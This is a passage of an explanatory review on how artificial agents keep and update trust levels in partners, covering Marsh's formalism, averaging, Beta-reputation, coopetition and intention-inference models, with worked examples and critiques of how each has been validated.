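# Dynamic trust as a regulator of cooperation between learning agents and people

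## What it means for trust to be a changing quantity

An artificial agent with dynamic trust keeps a running estimate of how much it can rely on each partner, revises the estimate as the partner acts, and adjusts how much it cooperates accordingly. Researchers have built such agents for traffic, for robots that share work with people, and for teams of software programs. Some researchers instead have the machine estimate how much a person trusts it.

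An automated car is on a motorway, in the lane next to a slip road. A human driver who wants to join in front of it has sped up, braked and drifted towards the line in the last few seconds. The automated car can slow down to open a gap. If the human takes the gap promptly, the car is only briefly delayed and traffic keeps flowing, but if the human hesitates, the cars behind have to brake unnecessarily. A car with a fixed rule treats this driver like any other, while a car with dynamic trust lowers its trust after each odd move and raises it again if the driving settles. *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates cars that do this by keeping a number between 0 and 1 for every vehicle near them. This may not work better than a sensible fixed setting, and finding out requires being clear about what the number represents.

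### Trust and its relatives

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still quotes, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who has nothing to lose, or who knows exactly what the machine will do next, doesn't need to trust it.

Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, such as not braking, not checking, or leaving the autopilot on. Reliance also depends on other things, so an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because the workload is too high. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were quicker to stop using the automated ones. Because trust and reliance can differ in this way, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight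 in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes collecting trust ratings at checkpoints and recording what people hand over to the machine, to find where the ratings and the behaviour don't match.

Trustworthiness is how reliable or cooperative the partner really is, and calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds trustworthiness overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a failed navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who distrusted automatic controllers, rejected them and lost their benefits. Calibration also depends on time scale, because trust can follow a partner's reliability from moment to moment or only its long-run average. Trust based on the average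 may be too high when a driver who is careful on most days is looking at a phone.

Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US military, notes conflicting findings on whether calibration improves results. One reason it gives is that if a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, it hardly matters which of them the team relies on. An agent could therefore have an accurate level of trust and gain nothing from it. Tests of dynamic trust need to measure collisions, payoffs or finished work as well as the accuracy of the trust estimate.

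Reputation is what others report about a partner. It lets trust form before any direct contact, and it can override experience. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often sounds for no reason. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, even though the alarm itself had not improved.

### Marsh's formalisation

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) gave artificial agents an early numerical model of trust. It distinguishes an agent's basic trust (its general disposition) from its general trust in a particular partner and its situational trust in that partner for a particular job. As an example of situational trust, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Each value ranges from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1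 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence. Zero is ambiguous because it can describe either a stranger or a partner whose good and bad conduct have cancelled out.

The agent computes its situational trust from what it stands to gain (utility), how much the matter means to it (importance) and its general trust in the partner:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

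It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Suppose the merging car assigns values of 0.8 to utility, 0.5 to importance, 0.3 to risk and 0.5 to the other driver's competence. If general trust is 0.6, situational trust is 0.24, which exceeds the threshold of about 0.14, so the car makes room. Lower general trust both reduces situational trust and raises the threshold. If it falls to 0.2, situational trust drops to 0.08 and the threshold rises to about 0.21, so the car holds its place. With these figures, the decision changes when general trust is about 0.41.

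Marsh discusses importance at length, but it multiplies both the trust score and the threshold, so it does not affect the decision whenever the agent already has a figure for the partner's competence. It does matter in a variant for urgent jobs, where it lowers the threshold. Negative numbers cause worse problems. A distrusted partner in a harmful situation gets a positive trust score, because two negatives multiply to a positive, and strong enough distrust can make the threshold negative. Marsh lists these cases, calls some of them nonsensical, and presents the formalism as a tool for precise discussion that others should repair.

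Later work kept the overall structure of Marsh's model, which gives each partner a trust value indexed by time and uses a threshold to turn that value into a choice. Marsh also recognised that agents can use their history in different ways. An "optimist" judges a partner by the highest trust value it remembers, a "pessimist" by the lowest and a "realist" by the average, so three agents with identical memories can act differently. Trust barely changes when a partner returns a favour, because the agent expected it, but if the partner refuses, trust falls more than it would after an ordinary refusal.

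### Who trusts whom

People also judge how much to trust a car. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) looks at drivers deciding when to let an automated vehicle drive itself. A driver who distrusts the system keeps the wheel when the machine would have done better, and one who overtrusts it endangers everybody nearby. The agent's trust, the trust level an artificial agent assigns to a partner, is a number in its own memory, but the agent can only infer human trust, the trust a person places in it.

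Published work often uses "trust" for both people's trust in machines and machines' trust in others. In their review of trust in driving, Pan and colleagues use the word for drivers' acceptance of automation and for cars' beliefs about their neighbours, although the mechanism they build concerns only the cars' beliefs. *From Human to Robot Interactions* (2023) separates the two directions and adds a reciprocal kind that combines them. Researchers have focused mostly on human trust. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) complained that research neglected mutual trust, and proposed that a robot track trust on both sides in real time.

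Researchers disagree about whether a one-way attitude counts as trust. Social robotics borrowed a model from management science in which A can trust B whether or not B trusts A. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) objects that trust is a mutual commitment by definition, and doubts that the disciplines are studying the same thing. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) makes the more modest and testable claim that the trust a robot expresses in a person may affect the person's trust in the robot. This causal claim needs to be settled even if the definition stays open, because if it is right, a car that lowers its trust in a driver and shows it may lead the driver to trust the car less in turn.

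It is hard even in principle for an agent to infer how much its partner trusts it. Marsh notes that the agent can ask but has no guarantee of a correct answer, especially from a partner who trusts it little. If the partner's trust in the agent matters, so does the partner's guess about the agent's trust in the partner, and so on without end.

### One rating or a history

Most studies of human trust have measured it once, with a questionnaire at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view. They object that two people can give the same rating at the same moment while one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling. An agent that has to plan its next ten moves with these people needs to distinguish between them.

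Rating trust before and after an interaction is more informative than rating it once, though less so than one might think. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that 60 people rated their trust in automation at 3.57 on average before using a chatbot and their trust in the chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. The increase is statistically significant, but because the first rating was of automation in general and the second of this chatbot, it may not be a change in any one attitude. Two ratings also can't show how trust changed while people were using the chatbot.

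On the alternative view, trust is a state whose next value depends on its present value and on what has just happened. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones with imperfect threat detectors and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. From earlier experiments, they took three regularities that a model of such ratings should reflect. Present trust depends heavily on the trust just before it, failures usually change trust more than successes do (negativity bias), and trust stabilizes over repeated interactions with the same machine.

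Asking people to rate their trust after every trial is practical in a laboratory but not in an emergency. Guo and Yang therefore estimate trust from the machine's record of successes and failures, with occasional ratings as a check. In modelling terms, human trust is a hidden state, meaning that it influences what the person does but the agent never observes it directly. Studies are slowly beginning to measure how trust changes over time. *CRiDiT* (2026) combines questionnaires before and after a chatbot session with a log that updates at each step. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that a growing number of studies cover repeated interactions, though the field often still measures reliance and calibration right after exposure.

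### Learning agents and a small game

Many agents in this literature learn their behaviour. A designer assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens. For example, the cars of Pan and colleagues lose reward for following too closely, accelerating jerkily and straying from the desired speed. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Pan and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

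In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each is part of the others' surroundings. A gap that was safe to offer early in training may become unsafe once neighbouring agents have learned to exploit it.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard simple model of this temptation. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

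If trust is only a forecast of the partner's next move, it gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate. Suppose the agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is always better, and its advantage, 1 + *p*, grows with trust.

Repeated interaction gives an agent a reason to cooperate, provided the partner reacts to what it does. Tit for Tat, a strategy made well known by the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, steady cooperation earns 30 points and steady defection earns 14. Useful trust is therefore an expectation about how the partner will respond to being treated well or badly. The other way to get cooperation is to change the agent's objective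 so that it includes others' interests. A trust level can set the share given to those interests, which is called the cooperation weight.

The National Academies distinguish cooperation, in which someone gives up an individual benefit for the team, from coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions. Merging involves both, because the car must yield even when that delays it by a second, and the two vehicles must not move into the same gap.

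### A fair test

If cars with dynamic trust collide less often than cars without it, the trust mechanism may only have made them more cautious on average, and a constant level of caution might have worked as well. Testing whether the changes in trust matter requires three versions of the system with the same learner, partners and task. One updates its trust after each interaction, another holds trust at a value chosen in advance (a static baseline), and the third has no trust variable. Comparing the first version with the third measures the total benefit of the trust mechanism, while comparing it with the second isolates the benefit of updating trust.

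When a test compares changing trust with fixed trust, the fixed value should be the best one that tuning can find. Otherwise, the static baseline could lose just because it was poorly tuned. The partners must differ from one another or change over time, because trust in a partner of constant reliability settles and then behaves much like a fixed value. All versions also need the same memory of past events, since a learner with memory can keep track of its partners without an explicit trust variable.

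*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a similar design with language models. Four players must escape a room by submitting a four-part password, and each knows one part. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin. Submitting a wrong password kills the player who submits it, but if nobody submits a password, a random player dies. Three players run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that fixes its reliability. Chen ran each model with and without memory of earlier games and counted the checks it bought, treating fewer checks as a sign of more trust.

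With memory and a reliable fourth player, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, at 6.2 and 5.7. Because each model is compared with itself, a model's general caution cannot explain the drop. The evidence that trusting improves scores is weaker, because it comes from comparing models that differ in much besides trust, and the experiment has no version with trust held fixed. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations also lack such a version, since they remove the trust mechanism but never hold trust constant.

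The choice of partner determines what a test can show. Tests with simulated people are easy to run and repeat, but the human drivers in *Trust-MARL* follow fixed formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes. They can be difficult to deal with, but they cannot come to trust or resent the car, so tests with them can examine the agent's trust but not human trust. Other learning agents do adjust their behavior, but they do so to earn rewards that a designer wrote. They have often trained together for far longer than two strangers on a road would interact, and may have developed habits that no outsider shares.

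People bring prior expectations to a partner and respond to what they think it is. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same controller ran the pump every time. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when people thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to that person. One possible explanation is that operators felt solely responsible for a machine's results but shared responsibility with a colleague. A simulated driver cannot reproduce this difference if its model doesn't include what kind of partner it believes it has.

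## How observed behaviour becomes a trust level

An agent that tracks trust needs a rule for turning a partner's behaviour into a number. It observes an act or an outcome, extracts a value from it (the trust signal) and uses that value to revise its trust level. Published rules differ at every step. Depending on the rule, agents that start at 0.5 and watch the same eight acts can finish with trust levels between 0.55 and 0.90.

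### A running average

In the merging simulations of Pan and colleagues, each automated car tracks the vehicles within 100 metres. When a neighbour acts, the signal is 1 if the act helps the observing car reach its goal and 0 otherwise. The car then averages the signal with its old trust level:

new trust = (1 − *a*) × old trust + *a* × signal

The weight *a* is the update rate. Pan and colleagues start trust at 0.5 and set *a* to 0.6, so the latest act supplies 60 per cent of the new trust level, the act before it 24 per cent and the one before that about 10 per cent. The car's trust in a neighbour therefore depends almost entirely on the neighbour's last three acts. With an update rate of 0.1, it would take the last 22 acts to supply 90 per cent of the trust level.

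If a driver has a 90% chance of cooperating each time, trust averages 0.9 in the long run at either update rate, which matches the driver's actual trustworthiness. With *a* at 0.6, trust varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.20, compared with 0.07 when *a* is 0.1. But at the slower rate, trust takes longer to reflect a real change in behaviour. If a driver who has always cooperated stops doing so, trust falls below 0.5 after one uncooperative act at the fast rate and after seven at the slow one.

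At the fast rate in these simulations, a single unhelpful act multiplies trust by 0.4. This always leaves trust below 0.4, the level at which the cars stop cooperating, however long the good record before it.

It is unclear how much driving three acts represent. Pan and colleagues write that trust changes after each interaction, but their formula updates it at every time step, and the cars exchange data ten times a second. If trust is updated that often, the car's trust in a driver is based on the last third of a second of driving.

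The signal also counts everything that does not help as 0, so a driver who holds a steady speed and affects nobody loses trust. Pan and colleagues describe the trust level as a belief about whether the neighbour intends to cooperate, but the signal records only whether the act was useful to the observer. A driver who brakes to let an ambulance through scores 0 if that delays the automated car, and a driver who leaves a gap while looking at a phone scores 1.

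Averaging gives good and bad acts equal weight, but the results can look like a negativity bias. At a trust level of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1, a helpful act adds 0.01 and an unhelpful one subtracts 0.09. The difference arises only because high trust has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Failures will therefore move trust in a reliable machine more than successes do, whether or not people weigh failures more heavily. To detect a real negativity bias, researchers need to fit a model that separates the weight of an event from the room left on the scale.

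### Separate totals for good and bad experiences

Guo and Yang built a model that does this. They designed it to predict human trust in a robot, but an artificial agent could use the same arithmetic for its own partners. It rests on the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two quantities, α and β, fix the shape of the curve, and here they work as running totals of good and bad experience. Each time the robot succeeds, α grows by a gain *ws*. Each time it fails, β grows by a gain *wf*. The predicted trust level is the mean of the curve:

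trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. If both totals start at 50, the trust level is 0.5. One success would raise it to 0.58 (70 ÷ 120), and one failure would instead lower it to 0.33 (50 ÷ 150).

If the robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust settles at

*r* × *ws* ÷ (*r* × *ws* + (1 − *r*) × *wf*)

For a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this is 18 ÷ (18 + 5), or about 0.78. If the two gains were equal, trust would settle at 0.9, the robot's true reliability. In this model, negativity bias therefore causes distrust, in Lee and See's sense, that more experience does not correct. With the same unequal gains, a robot that is 80 per cent reliable reaches a trust level of 0.62, and one that is 70 per cent reliable reaches 0.48. A robot would have to succeed almost 96 per cent of the time to reach a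 trust level of 0.9.

Even with unequal gains, a success can move trust as far as a failure does, or further. When the totals add up to 100, the two move trust equally far if trust is at one third. Below one third, a success moves it further because trust has much more room to rise than to fall.

Each new event also matters less than the one before, since the totals keep growing. This reproduces the way people's ratings settle as they get used to a machine, but it becomes a defect if the machine changes. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the model person in the example has a trust level of 0.77. If the robot then breaks down completely, it takes 26 failures in a row to bring trust to 0.5. A running average that starts at 0.9 drops below 0.5 after six failures at the slow update rate and after one at the fast rate. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume constant reliability, and suggest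 further work on robots that learn and improve.

They tested the model on the ratings of the 39 people who supervised drones. They treated each person in turn as a newcomer and learned from the other 38 what starting totals and gains to expect. They then gave the model the newcomer's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the drones' full record of successes and failures. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, ARMAV and Optimo.

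The comparison somewhat favours the new model. Optimo normally also uses the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot, but Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models had the same information. They also left out the simplest alternative, a model that repeats the person's last rating until the next one arrives. Since most ratings levelled off, such a model might have done quite well. The Beta model was more accurate when ratings were frequent. Its error was 0.059 when given every second rating and 0.085 when given every twenty-fifth.

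The averages hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging, and "disbelievers" hardly trusted the drones at all. Four people gave very low ratings almost throughout. The sorting used only two measures, a person's average (logarithmic) trust and how badly the model predicted that person, so a "Bayesian decision maker" is largely someone whose trust the model predicts well. An agent that relies on the model would need to detect early when its partner is not one.

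### Fast erosion and a record of violations

The Beta model estimates from data how much more a failure counts than a success, whereas Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, fix the difference in advance. They study organisations that cooperate and compete at once, such as car makers that share a platform, and they model actions that vary by degree, such as how much money or information a partner contributes.

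The signal compares the act with a baseline, which is what the observer was entitled to expect from a contract, a norm or past practice. The hyperbolic tangent function squeezes the difference into the range from −1 to 1, so an enormous breach does not count for much more than a large one. Contributing one unit more than expected produces a signal of about 0.76, and contributing one unit less produces about −0.76. A baseline improves on the traffic signal because somebody who does just what was agreed no longer counts as uncooperative, so the signal is 0 and trust does not change.

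Trust then changes in one of two ways:

if the signal is positive: change = 0.10 × signal × (1 − trust) × (1 − damage)

if the signal is negative: change = 0.30 × signal × trust × (1 + 0.5 × dependence)

The numbers are typical values from the paper. Dependence, from 0 to 1, is how much the observer needs this partner, so a breach by an essential supplier does more harm. Damage, also from 0 to 1, is a separate record of past violations. It jumps with each violation and fades by about 3 per cent per period, so about half is left after 23 periods.

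The erosion rate is three times the building rate, but the resulting changes in trust have that ratio only at a trust level of 0.5, with no damage and no dependence. At 0.9, a violation lowers trust 27 times as much as an equally large act of cooperation raises it. At 0.25, the two changes are the same size.

In Pant and Yu's equation, the factor (1 − damage) makes each increase in trust smaller, but trust still climbs towards 1 as long as cooperation continues and the damage fades. Pant and Yu call this factor a trust ceiling and argue that it stops trust from returning to its old level after a betrayal, but the equation sets no such limit. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a follow-up report, describes trust as building towards the gap that remains below the ceiling, which is a different rule and would cap trust.

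To validate the model, Pant and Yu picked five values for each of seven parameters and ran it under all 78,125 combinations. They report that negativity bias "emerges" robustly, with a median ratio of 3.0 between the erosion and building rates, which matches research on human trust. But they chose both rates themselves. The five building rates run from 0.05 to 0.15 and the five erosion rates from 0.15 to 0.45, and each erosion rate is exactly three times the corresponding building rate. Dividing every erosion rate by every building rate gives 25 ratios with a median of 3 and a mean of 3.48, close to the reported mean of 3.47. The result therefore follows from the chosen rates without any simulation, and it contains no information about people or organisations.

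The finding that trust erodes about 27 per cent faster in highly dependent relationships also follows directly from the erosion formula. Comparing dependence levels of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27.

Other results come from simulated histories and fit the theory badly. Pant and Yu measured trust after a severe violation followed by 35 periods of renewed cooperation, and divided it by trust before the violation. By their definition, a value above 1 means complete recovery. The median was 1.11, and more than three quarters of the settings exceeded 1. Pant and Yu nevertheless present this as evidence of lasting damage. Elsewhere in the same report they put the maximum recovery after a severe violation at 54 per cent, and the follow-up report cites that figure as experimentally confirmed. The brake partly explains the inconsistency. If the violation comes while trust is still growing,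 it only delays the growth, and 35 cooperative periods are enough for trust to pass its old level.

The tests also may not have exercised the whole model. In the formula, one parameter scales every signal by setting how strongly a departure from the baseline affects it, yet tripling that parameter changed none of the main results.

Pant and Yu also tested the model on the history of the alliance between Renault and Nissan. They simulated steady cooperation from 1999, a collapse after the arrest of the alliance's chairman, Carlos Ghosn, in November 2018, and a slow recovery. Simulated trust fell from about 1.0 to 0.15 in four periods and recovered to 0.45 over the next 23. They awarded the model 49 of 60 points for agreement with the documented history. However, they chose the erosion rate because accounts of the crisis describe a sudden collapse, and they entered the level of cooperation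 in each phase by hand. The exercise shows that the formula can produce a curve of the right shape. Nobody measured trust inside the two companies, as Pant and Yu acknowledge, so the curve cannot be compared with independent data.

These assumptions have already spread to training environments for learning agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) builds the three-to-one bias into a set of these environments and cites the Renault score as validation. Agents trained there will learn with the bias as part of their environment.

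Models fitted to individual people give better evidence on the bias. Guo and Yang found that failures had larger gains than successes for most participants. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) reports more varied results from a study of 51 people who supervised an autonomous robot. The fitted models classed 59.2 per cent of them as ambivalent, because good and bad performance changed their trust about equally. Another 32.6 per cent were pessimistic and reacted more to bad performance, while 8.2 per cent were optimistic and reacted more to good performance. Negativity bias is common enough that a model should allow for it, but an agent that assumed a three-to-one ratio for everyone would misjudge many of its partners.

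### Trust in a situation

All the rules so far require the agent to know who did what. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, wanted a rule for anonymous settings such as online games, where players may never meet again. In their method, Emergent Trust Learning, an agent watches what happens to itself and its surroundings. A support signal between 0 and 1 measures how favourable the outcome was, and a dissatisfaction signal of 0 or more measures harm, risk or unfairness. The trust level runs from −1 to 1 and changes at each step by

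α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-term trust − present trust)

Here α, β and γ are fixed weights, unrelated to the totals in the Beta model. The last term pulls trust back towards its smoothed history, which reduces the effect of one unusual event. The agent keeps trust between −1 and 1, inclusive. Steps do not shrink as trust nears either limit, so an agent can reach complete trust, which Marsh excluded as blind.

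One of their test environments is a tower with an agent on each of four floors. A platform with four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent may eat none, one or two units. The agents change floors at random after every round. An agent on the third floor from the top that finds the platform empty can infer that the two agents above it ate two units each. An agent on the bottom floor that finds it empty cannot tell who took too much, and those agents may be on any floor in the next round. Its falling trust is an estimate of how generous the agents as a group have been lately, and it applies equally to greedy and restrained agents.

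In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent can work out its partner's move from its own score. With the usual payoffs, it earns at least 3 points if the partner cooperated and at most 1 if the partner defected. The rule's success in that game is therefore weak evidence that it can judge partners when outcomes have many possible causes.

### One history under each rule

Suppose an agent starts with a trust level of 0.5. Its partner cooperates five times, fails to cooperate once, and then cooperates twice more. The table shows how the agent's trust changes over this history. The last column gives the number of consecutive cooperative acts needed after the lapse to restore trust to its level before the lapse.

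| Rule | After five cooperative acts | After the lapse | After two more cooperative acts | Acts needed to regain the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, *a* = 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Averaging, *a* = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Beta model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 8 |
| Pant and Yu's rule | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 9 |
| Emergent Trust Learning | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 4 |

Some of these rows depend on assumptions. The Beta model uses gains of 20 and 50 and starts with both totals at 50. In Pant and Yu's rule, each act is one unit above or below the baseline, the other values are typical, and the observer does not depend on the partner. Chen and colleagues publish no values for their three weights, so the last row uses 0.1 for support, 0.3 for dissatisfaction and 0.1 for the pull of history. It also sets each signal to 0 or 1 and moves long-term trust a tenth of the way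 towards present trust at every step. A starting level of 0.5 is already quite trusting on a scale from −1 to 1.

With averaging, the update rate matters more than the choice between some of the rival models. At a rate of 0.6, the partner's trust level falls by more than half of the scale after the lapse, and two good acts restore nearly all of the loss. At 0.1, the lapse barely lowers it. A plain average with a single update rate cannot make trust fall quickly and recover slowly, because the same rate applies to both.

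The starting totals in the Beta model matter too. If both begin at 10 instead of 50, trust still starts at 0.5, but it climbs to 0.92 after the five cooperative acts and drops to 0.65 after the lapse. The partner then needs 28 cooperative acts to regain the trust it lost. Two agents can report the same trust level even though one is far more certain of it. The width of the Beta distribution shows this difference, but an agent that acts only on the mean ignores it.

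The rules also differ in how they respond to the order of events. Fast averaging ends at 0.40 if the lapse comes last instead of sixth, and above 0.99 if it comes first. The Beta model ends at 0.66 in every case because it only adds up totals. The position of the lapse also matters little under Pant and Yu's rule, which ends close to 0.55 each time, since a late violation erodes more trust but an early one slows later growth. Recent acts deserve extra weight if the partner's behaviour drifts, but if it varies at random around a constant level, a rule that responds to order is reacting to noise.

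### What an unhelpful act can mean

No update rule can recover a distinction that the signal does not record. Suppose an automated car opens a gap, and the human driver who was about to take it brakes instead. The driver may have wanted to block the lane, a novice may have misjudged the distance, a lorry ahead may have slowed down, or the automated car's sensors may have placed the vehicle wrongly. A binary signal records 0 in all four cases, but the car should not respond to them all in the same way. It should become defensive towards a hostile driver and give a novice more room, and neither response makes sense if the lorry or the sensors were the cause.

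*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models games in which chance sometimes flips an action before it takes effect, so a player who meant to cooperate appears to defect. An older remedy is Generous Tit for Tat, a strategy that still cooperates after a fixed share of defections, whatever their cause. The paper proposes that the agent instead use probability theory to infer what its partner meant from what the partner did.

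How much an agent should adjust its trust after a single action depends on how noisy the situation is. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that its partner means well, chance flips one action in ten, and the partner defects. A hostile partner is unlikely but would very probably defect, while a friendly partner is likely but would defect only by accident. These two explanations are equally probable, so the agent should put the chance of hostility at 50 per cent. If chance flips only one action in fifty, the same defection raises that figure to about 84 per cent, and if it flips three in ten, to only 21 per cent. A fixed update rate tuned in one environment may therefore be badly wrong in another. Repeated defections help to separate malice from accident. With one flip in ten, a second defection in a row raises the chance of hostility to 90 per cent, provided that the partner's intention has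 not changed in between.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* describes a noise level beyond which two agents inferring each other's intentions both get them wrong and cooperation fails. The paper focuses on distinguishing accidents from intentional acts. To tell incompetence from bad luck, an agent would need a model of the task as well as of its partner's motives.

In a group, an agent also has to work out whom to blame. In the escape-room experiment with language models, Chen varied when the scripted player failed. When it failed in the first game and was reliable afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 settled at 2.1 checks per game, more than it made with a partner who never failed but far fewer than with a stranger. Gemini Pro kept checking about as much as it would with a stranger. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro also aimed their checks at the player who had failed. Other models that readily trusted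 a reliable partner targeted that player less. Neither a count of total checks nor a single trust level for the whole team would capture this difference.

### More than one trust level

An agent can keep track of why a partner failed by holding several trust levels for that partner. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) adopts a model with two performance components, capability and predictability, and one moral component, integrity. Under such a scheme, the agent would lower its trust in the novice driver's capability but not in their integrity. It would lower its trust in the integrity of the driver who deliberately blocks the lane. The agent can use the scheme to record the cause of an act, but it still has to decide which component the act bears on.

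Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, take some account of circumstances by comparing performance with an expectation that depends on the difficulty of the task. They set expected performance at

skill × (1.2 − 0.1 × (complexity − 1))

A robot with a skill of 0.7 is expected to score 0.84 on a task of complexity 1 and 0.56 on one of complexity 5. If it scores 0.70 on both, trust falls after the easy task, where it did worse than expected, and rises after the hard one, where it did better. A binary signal could not make this distinction. The drawback is that a robot gains no trust by meeting expectations, and the score it has to beat rises with its skill.

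The update rate in this model also varies. It starts from a small base, such as 0.05, rises after a run of good results and falls when results vary a lot. Trust also decays slightly over time, but less if performance has been consistent. This is meant to help the agent learn quickly from steady partners and slowly from erratic ones. A failure therefore counts for more after a long good record, the opposite of the Beta model.

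Obi and colleagues keep separate levels for competence, reliability and adaptability, but in the update equation all three start at 0.7 and respond to the same difference between performance and expectation. Unless another part of the model treats them differently, they will move together and act as a single trust level. For the levels to diverge, each needs its own evidence, such as accuracy for competence and variation between attempts for reliability. The tests used simulated teams of two to ten people and as many robots, and measured completed tasks and errors, so they cannot show whether real people revise their trust in this way. The tests also compared the model with Guo and Yang's, but the printed equation for Guo and Yang's model adds the gain for failures when the robot succeeds. This is probably a typing error, but if the simulations contained it, Guo and Yang's model was at a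 serious disadvantage.

A model by Ali and colleagues, which Obi and colleagues also tested, ties trust more closely to ability. For each capability that a task needs, the agent keeps a lower and an upper estimate of what its partner can do. Trust is 1 if the task demands less than the lower estimate, 0 if it demands more than the upper one, and falls linearly between the two. The agent then multiplies these values across capabilities. If it believes that a partner's strength lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a task that demands 0.6 gets a trust level of 0.5. If the task also needs a second capability that scores 0.5, overall trust drops to 0.25. Because trust depends on what each task demands, a partner can fail at a heavy job and keep full trust for light ones.

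### Updating during a task

Judging a partner only once, at the end of a task, also misses how it behaved along the way. A robot arm may deliver a tile safely after nearly hitting an obstacle, and the person beside it will have noticed. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) therefore updates a Beta model of human trust at each of the 20 steps in a task.

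The signal comes from demonstrations in which the person guides the arm through the task by hand. From these, a neural network learns to score any movement between −1 and 1, with higher scores for movements more like the person's. A step that scores above a fitted cut-off counts as a success and adds to α in proportion to its score, while a step that scores below it counts as a failure and adds to β. A discount factor reduces the weight of old experience, which removes the rigidity of Guo and Yang's ever-growing totals. In one run, estimated trust began at 16 per cent, fell below 10 per cent halfway through and finished at 21 per cent. In another, it dipped because the arm approached the obstacle too fast, although the delivery succeeded.

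After fitting, the gain was 3.79 for successes and 4.54 for failures. Dagdanov and colleagues see this as agreeing with earlier findings that failures affect trust more than successes do. The gains alone understate the asymmetry, because the formula multiplies the gain for a success by its score, which is at most 1, and the gain for a failure by an exponential of its score, which is at least 1. For a success that scores 0.5 and a failure that scores −0.5, the additions are about 1.9 and 7.5. Much of that fourfold difference comes from the form of the equation and would remain if the two gains were equal.

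Dagdanov and colleagues compared their step-by-step model with their own reconstruction of Guo and Yang's model in five further runs. The step-by-step model was slightly less accurate in the first two, with errors of 9.3 and 0.9 percentage points against 5.6 and 0.1. It was much more accurate in the last three, where its error fell from 8.9 to 0.2 points while the older model's stayed between 18 and 19. All five runs involved the same person, a 25-year-old man with technical experience of working with robots, who reported distrust every time. He gave ratings only after each task, so the comparison tests only the estimate at the end of each run. The model updates at every step to capture rises and dips in trust within a task, but there are no ratings to confirm them. Dagdanov and colleagues suggest that brain activity, eye movements or skin conductance might eventually provide a continuous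 measure.

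## How a trust level sets the degree of cooperation

A trust level affects behaviour only if some part of the agent's decision depends on it. Marsh's model uses trust only to decide whether to cooperate. Later designs also use it to set how much weight an agent gives to others' results, how strongly it returns favours, how often it experiments and whose messages it uses. Two agents that trust the same driver equally can therefore act in opposite ways.

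### Mixing two rewards

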